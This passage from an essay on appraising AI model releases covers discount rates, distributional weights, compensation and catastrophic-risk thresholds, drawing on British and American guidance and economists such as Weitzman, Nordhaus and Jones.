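| Falling value of an extra pound (μ) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth (g) | 2% | 1.5% |
| Rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Rate before risk | 2.5% | 1.875%, rounded to 2% |
| Allowance for risk | 1% | 1% |
| Standard rate | 3.5% | 3% |

The deduction for disasters reflects the chance of a very deep slump, when savings would be especially valuable. That chance gives people a reason to save more, which lowers the rate. Freeman and Groom rounded up to 2 per cent after looking at a survey, foreign guidance and the yields on inflation-linked government bonds.

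They also redefined the 1 per cent allowance for risk, which used to cover catastrophes in general and some risk that projects would become obsolete. It now reflects the fact that most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well, which is when people need them least. The allowance is about 0.5 per cent when estimated from social welfare and 1.9 per cent when estimated from market returns. Using each approach throughout gives a standard rate of roughly 2.4 per cent from time preference and 3.9 per cent from opportunity cost. The choice between the two approaches therefore matters less in Britain now than the 7 per cent example suggests, but it would still determine whether the hypothetical model is released.

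For distant years the proposed rates decline:

| Years from now | Standard projects | Protection against disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 2.5% | 1% |
| 76–125 | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Later | No set rate | No set rate |

Each rate applies only to its own years. To value £100 million of harm in year 60, an analyst discounts it at 2.5 per cent back to year 30 and at 3 per cent from year 30 to today, which gives £19.6 million. The old declining schedule gave £14.7 million.

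The rates decline because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. Then £100 due in a century is worth £37 today at the low rate and 76p at the high one. The average is £19, which is what a single rate of 1.7 per cent would give. Over ten years the equivalent single rate is 2.8 per cent. The low-growth future dominates the average more as the horizon lengthens. Freeman and Groom found that ordinary ups and downs in British consumption since 1830 are too mild to produce much of a decline. A larger decline requires the possibility of a lasting change in growth.

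Analysts need to consider deaths and injuries separately. Britain used to discount health at 1.5 per cent, on the grounds that a year of good health doesn't lose its value as people get richer. A health economist in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion from November 2026, adds that nobody can save health like money. Freeman and Groom want to drop the special rate but keep most of its effect. Analysts would raise the money value of health by perhaps 2 per cent a year and then discount it like everything else. If preventing a death is worth £2 million today, preventing one in 30 years would be worth £3.6 million then, or £1.5 million in present value at 3 per cent. An analyst who forgets to raise the value gets £0.8 million, and so leaves out almost half of the harm.

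HM Treasury updated the Green Book's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026, alongside the Budget. Ministers adopted the 3 per cent rate and promised a review every five years, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. They accepted 15 of the 23 June recommendations in full and five in part, and did not accept the other three. Adopting 3 per cent therefore doesn't settle whether officials may use 1.5 per cent for disaster protection, or whether they must convert health into money first. Both rules need to be checked against the October text.

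### American guidance

In Circular A-4, issued in 2003, the US Office of Management and Budget asked regulators to report results at two discount rates, 7 per cent, roughly the average pre-tax return on private capital, and 3 per cent, an estimate of social time preference. A revision in November 2023 replaced both with 2 per cent. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version (Executive Order 14192).

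The hypothetical model passes at 7 per cent and fails at 3, so an American agency would have to report both results and explain which it relied on. OMB (2026) also publishes yearly rates under a separate document, Circular A-94. Its nominal rates come from forecasts of market interest rates, and agencies use them for tasks such as comparing a lease with a purchase. They would be wrong for deciding how much protection non-users should get from an AI system.

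### If AI makes people much richer

AI could raise g itself. With δ at 0.5 per cent and μ at 1.25, growth of 10 per cent a year gives:

r = 0.5% + 1.25 × 10% = 13%

At that rate, £100 million of harm in 30 years is worth £2.6 million today. A developer that expected its industry to transform the economy could use the Ramsey rule to argue that harm decades from now hardly matters.

The argument is right for some people and some losses. Thirty years of such growth would turn an income of £30,000 into about £520,000, and somebody with that income would hardly notice the theft of £1,000. But the rule discounts a loss because the person who bears it has become richer, and a translator whose trade has disappeared may still have £30,000. With g at zero, the rate for her losses is 0.5 per cent, and £100 million of harm to people like her in thirty years is worth £86 million today. If their incomes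 fall by 1 per cent a year, the rate is −0.75 per cent and the same harm is worth £125 million.

Freeman and Groom would use one discount rate for everybody and account for diverging incomes by applying distributional weights to the estimated losses, with the weights changing over time. This is simpler than setting a separate rate for each group, and easier for a reviewer to check. However, an analyst who uses the 13 per cent rate without the weights assumes that the people who lose from AI share fully in the gains.

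Growth also raises the value of some harms. If the amount people would pay to avoid a risk of death grows in line with income, it also rises by 10 per cent a year, which nearly cancels the higher discount rate. Future deaths and injuries that would cost £100 million at today's values then have a present value of about £45 million instead of £2.6 million. Losses from cyberattacks may also grow with the economy, because there is more to steal.

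Nobody knows whether the boom will come. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 1.5 per cent. The present value of the harm is £2.6 million in the first case and £49 million in the second, for an average of £26 million. A single discount rate of 4.6 per cent would give the same result, which is well below the 7.7 per cent an analyst would get by averaging the two discount rates. Much of the late harm therefore stays in the total even when there is a real chance of explosive growth.

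Bond markets give little support to a forecast of 10 per cent. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that investors who expected explosive growth would save less and so push up real interest rates. In June 2026, British 30-year inflation-linked bonds yielded 2.2 per cent. Investors may be wrong, but a developer that uses 13 per cent should explain why it thinks they are.

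The developer must also use the same growth forecast throughout. Freeman and Groom found that some British departments forecast benefits using growth rates that conflict with the one assumed in the discount rate. A developer appraising an AI system could make the same mistake by assuming an economic boom when discounting harm but ordinary growth when estimating how much there will be to lose.

For transformational projects, including those that might change the growth rate of the whole economy, Freeman and Groom recommend explicit welfare analysis instead of a standard discount rate. An analyst would describe several possible futures, estimate how much different groups would have to live on in each, and add up their wellbeing directly. Few AI products need this; a booking assistant, for example, will not change national growth. But a release that its own developer expects to transform the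 economy does need it, because by the developer's own estimate the effects are large enough to justify the work.

### Safeguards against disaster

Some safeguards are most useful in a disaster. A team that can restore payments after a huge cyberattack does little in a normal year, but after an attack it helps people who have suddenly become poor. If their incomes have halved, an extra pound is worth 2.4 times as much to them as before (with μ at 1.25). Freeman and Groom compare such spending to insurance. Instead of adding the usual 1 percentage point to the discount rate for risk, they would subtract 0.5, which lowers the rate from 3 to 1.5 per cent. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks, and each project would need the Treasury's consent.

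Preparing for a massive AI-enabled attack on power grids or payment systems would seem to fit, but a filter that stops routine fraud would not, because it prevents about as much harm in good years as in bad ones.

If the appraisal of a safeguard discounts a disaster at the lower rate, the appraisal of the release that makes the disaster possible should discount it at the same rate. Otherwise the two decisions can contradict each other. Suppose a release brings £60 million of benefits now and an expected disaster loss of £100 million in year 20. At 3 per cent, the loss has a present value of £55 million, so the release passes. A safeguard that costs £65 million now and prevents the whole loss also passes, because at 1.5 per cent the loss has a present value of £74 million. Society would then spend £65 million to prevent the harm from a release that brings £60 million of benefits.

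The lower rate is also a crude substitute for valuing the disaster directly. It raises the value of a safeguard against a disaster next year by only about 1.5 per cent, although people whose incomes have halved would value each pound 2.4 times as much. The lower rate multiplies the value by 2.4 only when the disaster is almost 60 years away. Most of the AI disasters that worry people would come sooner than that, so it would be better to multiply the losses in the disaster scenario by 2.4 and discount them at the rate before any adjustment for risk.

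The old British discount rate included an allowance for catastrophe, because a catastrophe might wipe out a project's returns. If an analyst applied that reasoning to a danger created by AI, a more dangerous release would get a higher discount rate, and its later harm would count for less. The analyst should instead count the danger as a cost of the release.

### People not yet born

Ramsey thought pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "weakness of the imagination". CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, told the Treasury's review to set δ at zero. The usual evidence for a positive δ is that people prefer good things sooner, but a person who would rather have a holiday this year than later is choosing only for herself. When a developer and its customers benefit now and a child born in 2045 is harmed, the impatience of those who benefit is not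 evidence of how much the child's loss matters.

Kenneth Arrow defended a positive rate of pure time preference (δ) in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999). If every future person counts equally and there are very many of them, a small lasting gain for all of them can justify almost any sacrifice today. People now alive might have to save most of their income. Arrow thought morality could not demand that, and that people may give some priority to themselves and those close to them. His argument is a fair defence of declining to make enormous sacrifices for the future, but a weaker defence of harming future people, as releasing a dangerous model would.

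Experts disagree about δ. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed about 200 of them and found that the most common answer was zero, the median 0.5 per cent and the mean 1.1 per cent. Freeman and Groom kept 0.5 per cent in their review but acknowledged that good evidence about society's preferences is scarce.

The dispute over δ matters less for most AI appraisals than its prominence suggests. Setting δ to zero lowers the standard rate from 3 to 2.5 per cent, which raises the present value of £100 million of harm in 30 years from £41 million to £48 million. Over several centuries δ can decide the result, since even 0.5 per cent halves the weight of a person's wellbeing every 139 years. But a zero δ also gives distant benefits more weight, so people who reject pure time preference have a stronger reason both to want a release that would speed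 up medical research by a year and to fear any lasting damage it might do.

British officials used to test very long-term projects with δ at both 0.5 per cent and zero. Freeman and Groom recommend that officials stop testing alternative discount rates altogether, because the Treasury should state one view of social welfare and apply it consistently. For projects that affect future generations, they recommend publishing the undiscounted gains and losses over time and discussing fairness separately.

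A single official rate stops departments from choosing whichever one suits them, but an AI company has no official rate to follow. It should therefore publish the rate at which its recommendation changes, along with the yearly gains and losses. For the hypothetical model, it would publish a break-even rate of 3.3 per cent, gains of £20 million a year until year 5, and losses of £15 million a year from year 11.

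## Weighting losses by who bears them

Analysts use a discount rate to adjust a loss for when it happens. They can also weight it by who bears it, because having £500 stolen usually harms a cleaner more than a surgeon. Most analysts don't do this, and their totals then rely on the argument that the people who gain could compensate the people who lose, even though nobody has to pay that compensation.

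### Winners who could compensate losers

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the test, now named after them, of whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, British tariffs that had kept grain expensive. Landlords lost rent, but everyone else gained more from cheaper bread, and Kaldor left it to politicians to decide whether to compensate the landlords.

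Economists like the test because they can apply it without comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. The stricter Pareto test rejects any change that leaves even one person worse off, which would rule out nearly every road and AI release.

Kaldor's landlords were rich, but the result of his test is the same when the losers are poor. Suppose an AI system brings its users £100 million and costs non-users £60 million, mostly through fraud. The release passes because the users could compensate the non-users in full and still keep £40 million, even though in practice they pay them nothing.

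Hicks replied in 1941 that if a society applies the test to many decisions, the gains and losses will fall on different people each time, and almost everyone will end up better off. This is plausible for roads, since a family that puts up with the noise of one bypass drives on dozens of others. It's also plausible for an office worker who loses a little through one AI system and gains from five more. It fails for people who lose every time, such as a pensioner who uses no AI and whose phone number is on many fraudsters' lists. An appraisal should therefore report whether the people it expects to lose are likely to gain from AI in other ways.

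### The British formula

The UK government lets officials drop the assumption that a pound is worth the same to everyone. They multiply each group's gain or loss by a distributional weight:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

The exponent plays the same role as μ in the Ramsey rule. With an exponent of zero, every pound would count equally. Officials first adjust incomes for household size, because £30,000 goes further for one person than for a family of four.

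If the users in the example have 1.5 times the median income and the non-users have half of it, the result reverses:

| | Change (£ million) | Weight | Weighted change (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | +100 | 0.59 | +59 |
| Non-users | −60 | 2.46 | −148 |
| Total | +40 | | −89 |

The weighted total means the release does as much damage as taking £89 million from median-income households. Officials must show the weighted total next to the unweighted one, so that ministers can see how much difference the weights make.

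Any exponent above about 0.46 produces this reversal. The release would narrowly fail even if the non-users had median incomes rather than low ones, because the users are well off and their gain counts as only £59 million. A reviewer should therefore check the income assumed for users as carefully as the income assumed for non-users.

The formula works best for small losses. A household with an income of £15,000 a year, in a country where the median is £30,000, might lose £5,000 to a caller using a cloned voice and have to absorb the loss within the year. Each pound lost hurts more than the one before, so the average weight per pound is about 3.2, higher than the 2.46 the formula gives.

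### The disagreement of 2026

Two independent reviews gave the British government opposite advice about weights. In May, the Department for Transport's review panel acknowledged a theoretical case for them but recommended against using them in transport appraisal, where officials currently describe distributional effects in words. In June, Freeman and Groom found that departments used weights inconsistently and recommended using them "as a matter of course", with an exponent of 1.25. They considered weights essential to their plan for a single schedule of discount rates.

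The panel's first objection was that analysts seldom know the incomes of the people who benefit. Instead, they use an average for a region or for all the users of a line, which the panel called a blunt and rather arbitrary instrument. The problem is at least as bad for AI. A developer knows which firms pay for its model, but not the incomes of those firms' shareholders and customers. Fraud victims are scattered, though banks and police hold records from which researchers could estimate their incomes. The incomes of a data centre's neighbours are easier to estimate, because official statistics cover their area.

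Using a group's average income can also make its weight far too low. Suppose half the victims live on a quarter of the national median income and half on 1.75 times it. Their average income equals the national median, which gives a weight of 1, but their individual weights average about 3.3. An analyst can avoid most of this error by splitting each group into income bands before applying the formula.

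The second objection was that gains are often passed on to other people. Better public transport raises nearby rents, so landlords may end up with the gains instead of the passengers whose incomes the analyst looked up. Gains from AI are probably passed on just as much, from the firm that adopts a model to its customers, its shareholders or the company that sells it computing power. Some losses are passed on too. British banks have had to reimburse most victims of one common type of fraud since October 2024, up to £85,000 a claim, and may recover the money from all their customers. But people cannot pass on physical injuries. The objection is therefore a good reason to be cautious about weighting users' gains, but not to leave physical harm to non-users unweighted.

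Weighting also changes how transfers are counted. As the panel notes, they cancel out only if both sides' income has equal social value. Suppose a data centre adds £10 million to the electricity bills of households on three quarters of the median income, and the money goes to shareholders on twice the median. The unweighted total is zero, but the weighted total is a loss of £10.5 million. Wages that workers lose and their employer saves would no longer cancel out either.

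The panel's last objection was that governments have better ways to redistribute income than transport projects. The economist Arnold Harberger made this point more sharply in *On the Use of Distributional Weights in Social Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1978), where he imagined camels carrying ice cream from a rich oasis to a poor one. If the rich oasis is four times as rich as the poor one, the British formula would approve the journey even if 83 per cent of the ice cream melted on the way, although sending money would be much less wasteful.

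That argument is strong where somebody can send the money. Within one country, a government can tax the users of an AI system and raise benefits for poorer households, although benefits depend on income rather than on who was defrauded. It cannot pay a victim in another country this way. Official accounts of who gains and loses also leave out people abroad. HM Treasury's *Impact on households* (2026), which estimates how the 2026 Budget affects households at different incomes, excludes both changes to regulation and people who live outside the UK.

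The argument from better instruments is therefore weakest for people abroad who lose out, but the weights are also hardest to use for them. For someone on a tenth of the British median income, the formula gives a weight of about 20. A loss of £3 million to such people would cancel the users' gain of £100 million, and losses in poor countries are often the hardest to estimate. An appraiser could reasonably report the £3 million figure and ask whether losses abroad are likely to exceed it, which takes less evidence than estimating a weighted world total.

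### What governments have decided

HM Treasury describes its update of 28 October 2026 only as a change to the approach to discounting, and the University of York's announcement of the accepted recommendations does not mention weights, so the exponent of 1.3 in the February text may well still stand. Officials should confirm this in the Treasury's formal response, published with its *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026). For the AI system in the example, the difference is small, since an exponent of 1.25 gives a loss of £82 million instead of £89 million.

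In the United States, the 2023 revision of Circular A-4 allowed federal agencies to weight costs and benefits by income, with a suggested exponent of 1.4. Using that exponent, the loss would have been about £102 million. The revision was withdrawn in 2025 and the 2003 version restored. Under that version, agencies should describe distributional effects separately, so an American agency would now report a net gain of 40 million and describe who loses.

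### Equal values for time and for lives

Transport analysts already implicitly weight some losses by income. Richer travellers will generally pay more to save an hour, but British analysts value everyone's leisure and commuting time at one national average. If a poorer traveller would pay £3 to save an hour and a richer one £9, valuing both hours at £6 doubles the weight on the poorer traveller's time and cuts the weight on the richer traveller's by a third.

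The standard value for preventing a death works in the same way. The panel that rejected explicit weights was broadly content with the national time values, so its real disagreement with Freeman and Groom is narrower than it looks. (Time spent travelling for work is an exception. Its value varies with the type of transport and the length of the trip, so an hour saved for a high-earning rail passenger counts for more.)

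Anyone who adds explicit weights to an appraisal therefore has to avoid weighting the same harm twice. Suppose the standard value of preventing a death is £2 million, and willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to income. People on half the median income would then pay £1 million between them to prevent one expected death. Multiplying that by their weight of 2.46 gives £2.46 million. Multiplying the standard value by the same weight gives £4.9 million, twice the amount the formula gives.

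In the example, if the £60 million of harm to non-users had consisted of injuries at standard values, this mistake would have doubled the weighted loss from £74 million to £148 million. With the correct figure, the release would still fail, but by £15 million rather than £89 million. It's simplest to leave deaths, injuries and leisure time at their standard values and apply weights only to money.

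### Lives in poorer countries

The opposite choice is to let the value of preventing a death fall with income. If willingness to pay is proportional to income, the American figure of $14.2 million becomes $710,000 in a country with a twentieth of American income per head. If willingness to pay falls faster than income, with an elasticity of 1.5, the figure is about $159,000.

A company that wants to test delivery drones might expect two bystander deaths wherever it does so. Those deaths would cost $28.4 million in the United States and $1.4 million in the poorer country, so the appraisal would favor testing there. In 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed a notorious memo that applied this logic to toxic waste and called it impeccable. He later said the memo was meant ironically. A few years later, economists working on a United Nations climate report valued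 deaths in poor countries at a small fraction of deaths in rich ones, and several governments objected strongly.

Income-based values are appropriate when the people who pay for protection are also the people it protects. A poor country that spent $14 million of its own money to prevent each road death would have little left for clinics and schools, and its citizens might well prefer a lower figure. This justification does not cover a foreign company that puts those citizens at risk for its own profit, because the company is not making the choice on their behalf.

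An analyst who insists on income-based values should at least apply the distributional weights too. With American income as the reference, the weight for the poorer country is 49, which raises the value of a death there from $710,000 to about $35 million, more than the American value. Few appraisers would want to defend either number in public. Using the same value for every death, wherever it happens, gives a figure between the two and removes the incentive to move the danger to poorer people.

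### Tables, floors and compensation

Weights reflect only income, so they don't account for disability, age or race, and £60 million of losses counts the same whether it falls on 30,000 people or on 20 million. The UK government expects officials to consider how a proposal affects people with legally protected characteristics. Officials can cover a small effect in a sentence, but for a highly significant one they should estimate how it changes each group's welfare.

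A plain table of winners and losers supplies much of what the weights leave out:

| Group | People | Income relative to the median | Change per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2 million | 1.5 | +£50 |
| Non-users | 30,000 | 0.5 | −£2,000 |

Many readers would object to this release before seeing any weighted total. The table doesn't depend on a disputable exponent, and every organisation that appraises an AI system could produce such a table. However, it doesn't include a rule for deciding, so a committee that wants to approve the release can still do so after reading it.

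A floor rules out any option that pushes a group below some minimum, however much other people gain. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set one for physical danger in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. Members of the public should normally face a risk of death of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year from a hazard imposed on them for society's benefit. A regulator could apply that limit directly to people who live beside a turbine or walk among delivery robots.

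Floors for money are harder to apply because their strictness depends on how large a group has to be. If a single household counts as a group, the floor blocks any release that ruins one family, which is nearly as strict as the Pareto test. If the group is "all pensioners", a few thousand ruined people barely change the average. The group has to be one that the developer could identify beforehand and act to protect, such as people over 75 who still bank by telephone.

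The most direct way to deal with the Kaldor-Hicks problem is for the winners to actually compensate the losers. Under the Land Compensation Act 1973, owners in England and Wales can claim compensation if noise or fumes from a new road reduce their property's value. A data centre's operator could offer neighbours the same terms, and preferably extend them to tenants.

Fraud victims are much harder to find. Suppose users pay into a fund that costs £6 million to run. If it repays the whole £60 million, the users keep £34 million and the weighted total is about £20 million. If it repays only half the losses, the weighted total is a loss of £36 million. The release passes only if the fund covers at least about 82 per cent of the losses, so a developer that promises compensation should have to show how it would find enough victims to do that. Money also cannot compensate someone who has died, and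 a generous fund would attract false claims.

Compensation can cross borders even though taxes and benefits don't. Since the 1970s, companies that receive oil by sea have paid into international funds that compensate people harmed by tanker spills in any member country, usually when the shipowner's liability falls short. AI developers could pay a similar levy, which would spare a victim in Nairobi having to prove which model the fraudster used. But an oil slick is easy to recognise, while AI's part in a fraud may not be, so the fund's administrators would have to decide whether to pay when nobody can tell if AI was involved.

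## Rare disasters and releases that cannot be undone

A compensation fund can repay victims only if their losses are small compared with the users' gains. Some AI releases have a small chance of causing a loss that no fund could repay. Analysts normally multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results, but the total becomes unreliable when one improbable outcome dominates it.

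Suppose a release would bring £2 billion of net benefit after counting fraud, injuries and other routine harm. It would also make it slightly more likely that attackers shut down power and payments for weeks, at a cost of £1 trillion, about a third of what the UK produces in a year. The switching value for the added probability is:

£2 billion ÷ £1 trillion = 0.2%

If the release adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability of the attack, the expected loss is £1 billion and the release still passes, with an expected net gain of £1 billion. But the actual outcome would be either a gain of £2 billion or a loss of £998 billion. An insurer can plan around an average because it holds thousands of unrelated risks, whereas a country faces this risk once. Each pound lost also matters more when the loss is large. If the attack cost everyone a third of a year's income, each pound lost would count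 for about 1.3 times its usual value (with μ at 1.25), and the switching value would fall to 0.16 per cent.

The probability of disaster matters far more than anything else in this appraisal. At 0.01 per cent the release is worth £1.9 billion, and at 1 per cent it loses £8 billion. A 10 per cent error in the routine benefits changes the result by only £200 million.

### Who can estimate the probability

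A record of releases without disaster is little help in estimating the risk of a rare one. To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that the chance of disaster is below 0.2 per cent per release, an analyst would need about 1,500 comparable releases, all without disaster. No developer has made that many, and last year's models are not comparable with this year's.

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. That estimate covers AI as a whole, and nobody knows how to divide it among individual releases.

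Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. They suggest asking different assessors about each step. For a biological attack, the steps might be having the idea, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it and releasing it. Using separate assessors makes it harder for anyone to steer the result, but small disagreements about each step multiply. Five steps with a 25 per cent chance each give 0.1 per cent overall, and five with a 35 per cent chance each give 0.5 per cent. The hypothetical release passes on the first estimate and fails on the second, and few experts could justify choosing one over the other.

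A developer that cannot tell whether the true figure is above or below 0.2 per cent should report the switching value and the evidence on each side of it, rather than a positive net present value.

### The dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

More data might not solve the problem. Weitzman (2009) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that, under certain assumptions, the expected cost of a catastrophe has no upper limit, a result economists call the dismal theorem.

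The argument starts from the idea behind the Ramsey rule, that an extra pound is worth more to a poorer person. If μ is 2, people reduced to a tenth of today's consumption value an extra pound 100 times as much as people do now, and people reduced to a hundredth value it 10,000 times as much.

The estimated chance of such a collapse depends on how well analysts know the spread of outcomes. If outcomes follow a bell curve whose spread is known, a result six standard deviations below the average has a chance of about one in a billion. In practice, analysts have to estimate the spread and may underestimate it. With only ten observations, allowing for that error raises the chance to about 1 in 15,000. Statisticians call this a fat tail, meaning that the probability shrinks slowly as outcomes get worse.

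In his model, Weitzman multiplied the probability of each outcome by the value of an extra pound in that outcome. As outcomes get worse, that value rises faster than the probability falls, so the total grows without limit. The model implies that people would give up an unlimited amount today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. Further observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them removes the problem.

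Weitzman did not take the infinity literally, and made the total finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which represents the end of civilisation. He tied this minimum to a figure similar to the value of a statistical life. If that figure is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the minimum is about 1 per cent of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1 per cent, and an extra pound at the minimum is worth 100 times as much as in the first case. The total therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody knows how to choose.

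William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs unusually strong assumptions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, used a simpler model in which the probability of consumption falling to a fraction c of its present level shrinks in line with c^k. A low k means a fat tail. The value of an extra pound rises in line with c^(−μ), and its expected value stays finite as long as:

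μ < k + 1

He then looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimates of k ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. With k at 3, the result would be infinite only if μ were at least 4, a higher value than economists normally find.

Nordhaus also objected that the theorem's assumptions lead to absurd choices. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely it is to hit. The theorem also doesn't include a choice between policies. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they would make no difference to that choice, however terrible they were. The same applies to an AI disaster that would be equally likely with or without a particular release.

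Nordhaus is persuasive about the infinity, but his data are less informative about AI. Countries that collapsed after 1950 could still trade with the rest of the world and get help from it, which would not be possible in a global disaster. His reply also does not refute Weitzman's more modest point that the answer can depend on how far into the tail of the distribution an analyst looks.

Nordhaus gives a practical test for this. A planner deciding how far to build from an earthquake fault can calculate the distance using the worst earthquake expected in a century, then repeat the calculation for rarer ones. If the distance soon stops changing, the planner can ignore even rarer earthquakes, but if it keeps growing, there is no best distance.

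The table applies this check to the £2 billion release, assuming a 1 per cent chance of a £10 billion loss. Each row adds a loss ten times larger than the one before, and the columns differ in how much the probability falls from one row to the next.

| Size of loss | Expected loss if 100 times less likely | If 10 times less likely | If 5 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 billion | £100 million | £100 million | £100 million |
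| £100 billion | £10 million | £100 million | £200 million |
| £1 trillion | £1 million | £100 million | £400 million |
| £10 trillion | £0.1 million | £100 million | £800 million |
| £100 trillion | £0.01 million | £100 million | £1,600 million |
| Total | £111 million | £500 million | £3,100 million |

In the last column, the release passes if the analyst stops at £10 trillion, but adding one more row makes it fail. A reviewer should therefore ask the analyst to repeat the calculation with rarer and larger losses.

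### Weighing growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) studies the most extreme case, an AI that makes everyone much richer but might kill everyone. Jones assumes that the AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and that each year of use carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times a person's yearly consumption of $40,000. Another year of AI therefore adds 10 per cent to consumption, while a 1 per cent chance of losing six times consumption is an expected loss of about 6 per cent. The gain is larger than the loss, so the extra year is worth having.

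As people get richer, extra consumption does less for them and their lives become more valuable by comparison. Society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. If μ is 1, that takes 40 years, and people end up 55 times richer after running a one-in-three risk of extinction. If μ is 2, it takes 4.5 years, and consumption rises by 57 per cent with a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the expected loss is 12 per cent from the start, so society should never switch the AI on.

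In a second model, the risk comes all at once when society adopts the AI. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| μ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When μ is above 1, extra consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, so even unlimited wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does. The benefit of living longer has no such limit. Halving the death rate in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people can weigh those extra years directly against the years they might lose. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but can raise it above 90 per cent if AI also extends their lives.

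These percentages would be badly misleading as limits for a single product, because they assume the benefits of transforming the whole economy. A release worth £2 billion offers far less. At £2 million per death, the deaths of all 69 million UK residents would cost about £138 trillion, so the release's expected harm would exceed its benefit if it added more than a 1-in-69,000 chance of killing them all.

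Jones also assumes that everybody shares equally in the growth. A non-user who faced the danger but received none of the gains would have no reason to accept any risk. In the model, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk.

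Jones published a journal version in 2024, also called *The AI Dilemma*, and then asked how much society should spend on reducing the danger. An American who values their life at $10 million would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, which is more than a year's output per person. The central case in Jones's 2025 paper assumes that extinction has a 1 per cent chance over a decade, that safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, even if the calculation places no value on future generations.

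The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or the spending achieved too little. Jones had to assume how effective the spending would be. If spending one year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable risk instead of half, his central estimate would also be zero. His papers are therefore more useful for identifying which facts matter than for setting a budget.

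### Limits on risk in transport and industry

Regulators of dangerous industries usually set limits on risk in advance instead of relying on a total. Britain's nuclear regulator uses the Health and Safety Executive's limit of a 1 in 10,000 annual risk to a member of the public, and considers an annual risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours.

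Many small accidents and one enormous one can pose the same risk to each person, so regulators can't tell them apart using only a limit on individual risk. If every UK resident faces a 1-in-a-million risk of death each year, this could mean about 69 separate deaths a year or a 1-in-a-million chance each year that everybody dies at once. Regulators therefore also use frequency-number curves, which show how often accidents that kill at least a given number of people are expected to happen. They draw a limit line on the same graph, and a hazard's curve has to stay below it.

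The slope of the line determines how much extra weight large accidents get. A Dutch guideline for industrial sites allows accidents that kill 10 or more people at most once in 100,000 years, and accidents that kill 100 or more at most once in 10 million years. Accidents that kill ten times as many people must therefore be 100 times rarer. If every expected death had equal weight, they would have to be only ten times rarer.

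Official limits on the chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people vary enormously, according to a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues. British rules for transporting dangerous substances treated a chance of 1 in a million a year as acceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels required 1 in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Few based them on a cost-benefit analysis, so an AI regulator that borrowed one would be relying more on precedent than on calculation.

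When a risk falls between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels, operators must often make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For example, a £30 million safeguard that lowers the chance of a £1 trillion loss by 0.002 percentage points has an expected benefit of £20 million. It fails a cost-benefit test, before any adjustment for the lower discount rate that disaster protection may deserve. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the operator must still buy the safeguard, and would have to even if it cost £60 million. Critics find the principle vague and worry that it stifles innovation, but it presses operators to keep improving after they have met the minimum standard.

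### Thresholds for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers of the most capable AI systems adopt similar limits. A developer using a risk threshold might rule out any release that would raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Companies already used capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do something dangerous. Capabilities are much easier to test than risk, but a dangerous capability does little harm if attackers cannot get the model or their targets have good defences.

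The researchers recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator allows a release to add at most 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that causes £1 trillion in damage, and analysts expect a 5 per cent chance each year that a capable group will attempt one. The model may then raise an attempt's chance of success by no more than 1 percentage point. Engineers can work out which test results correspond to that increase and require safeguards before a model reaches them. The researchers think risk estimates are currently too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision.

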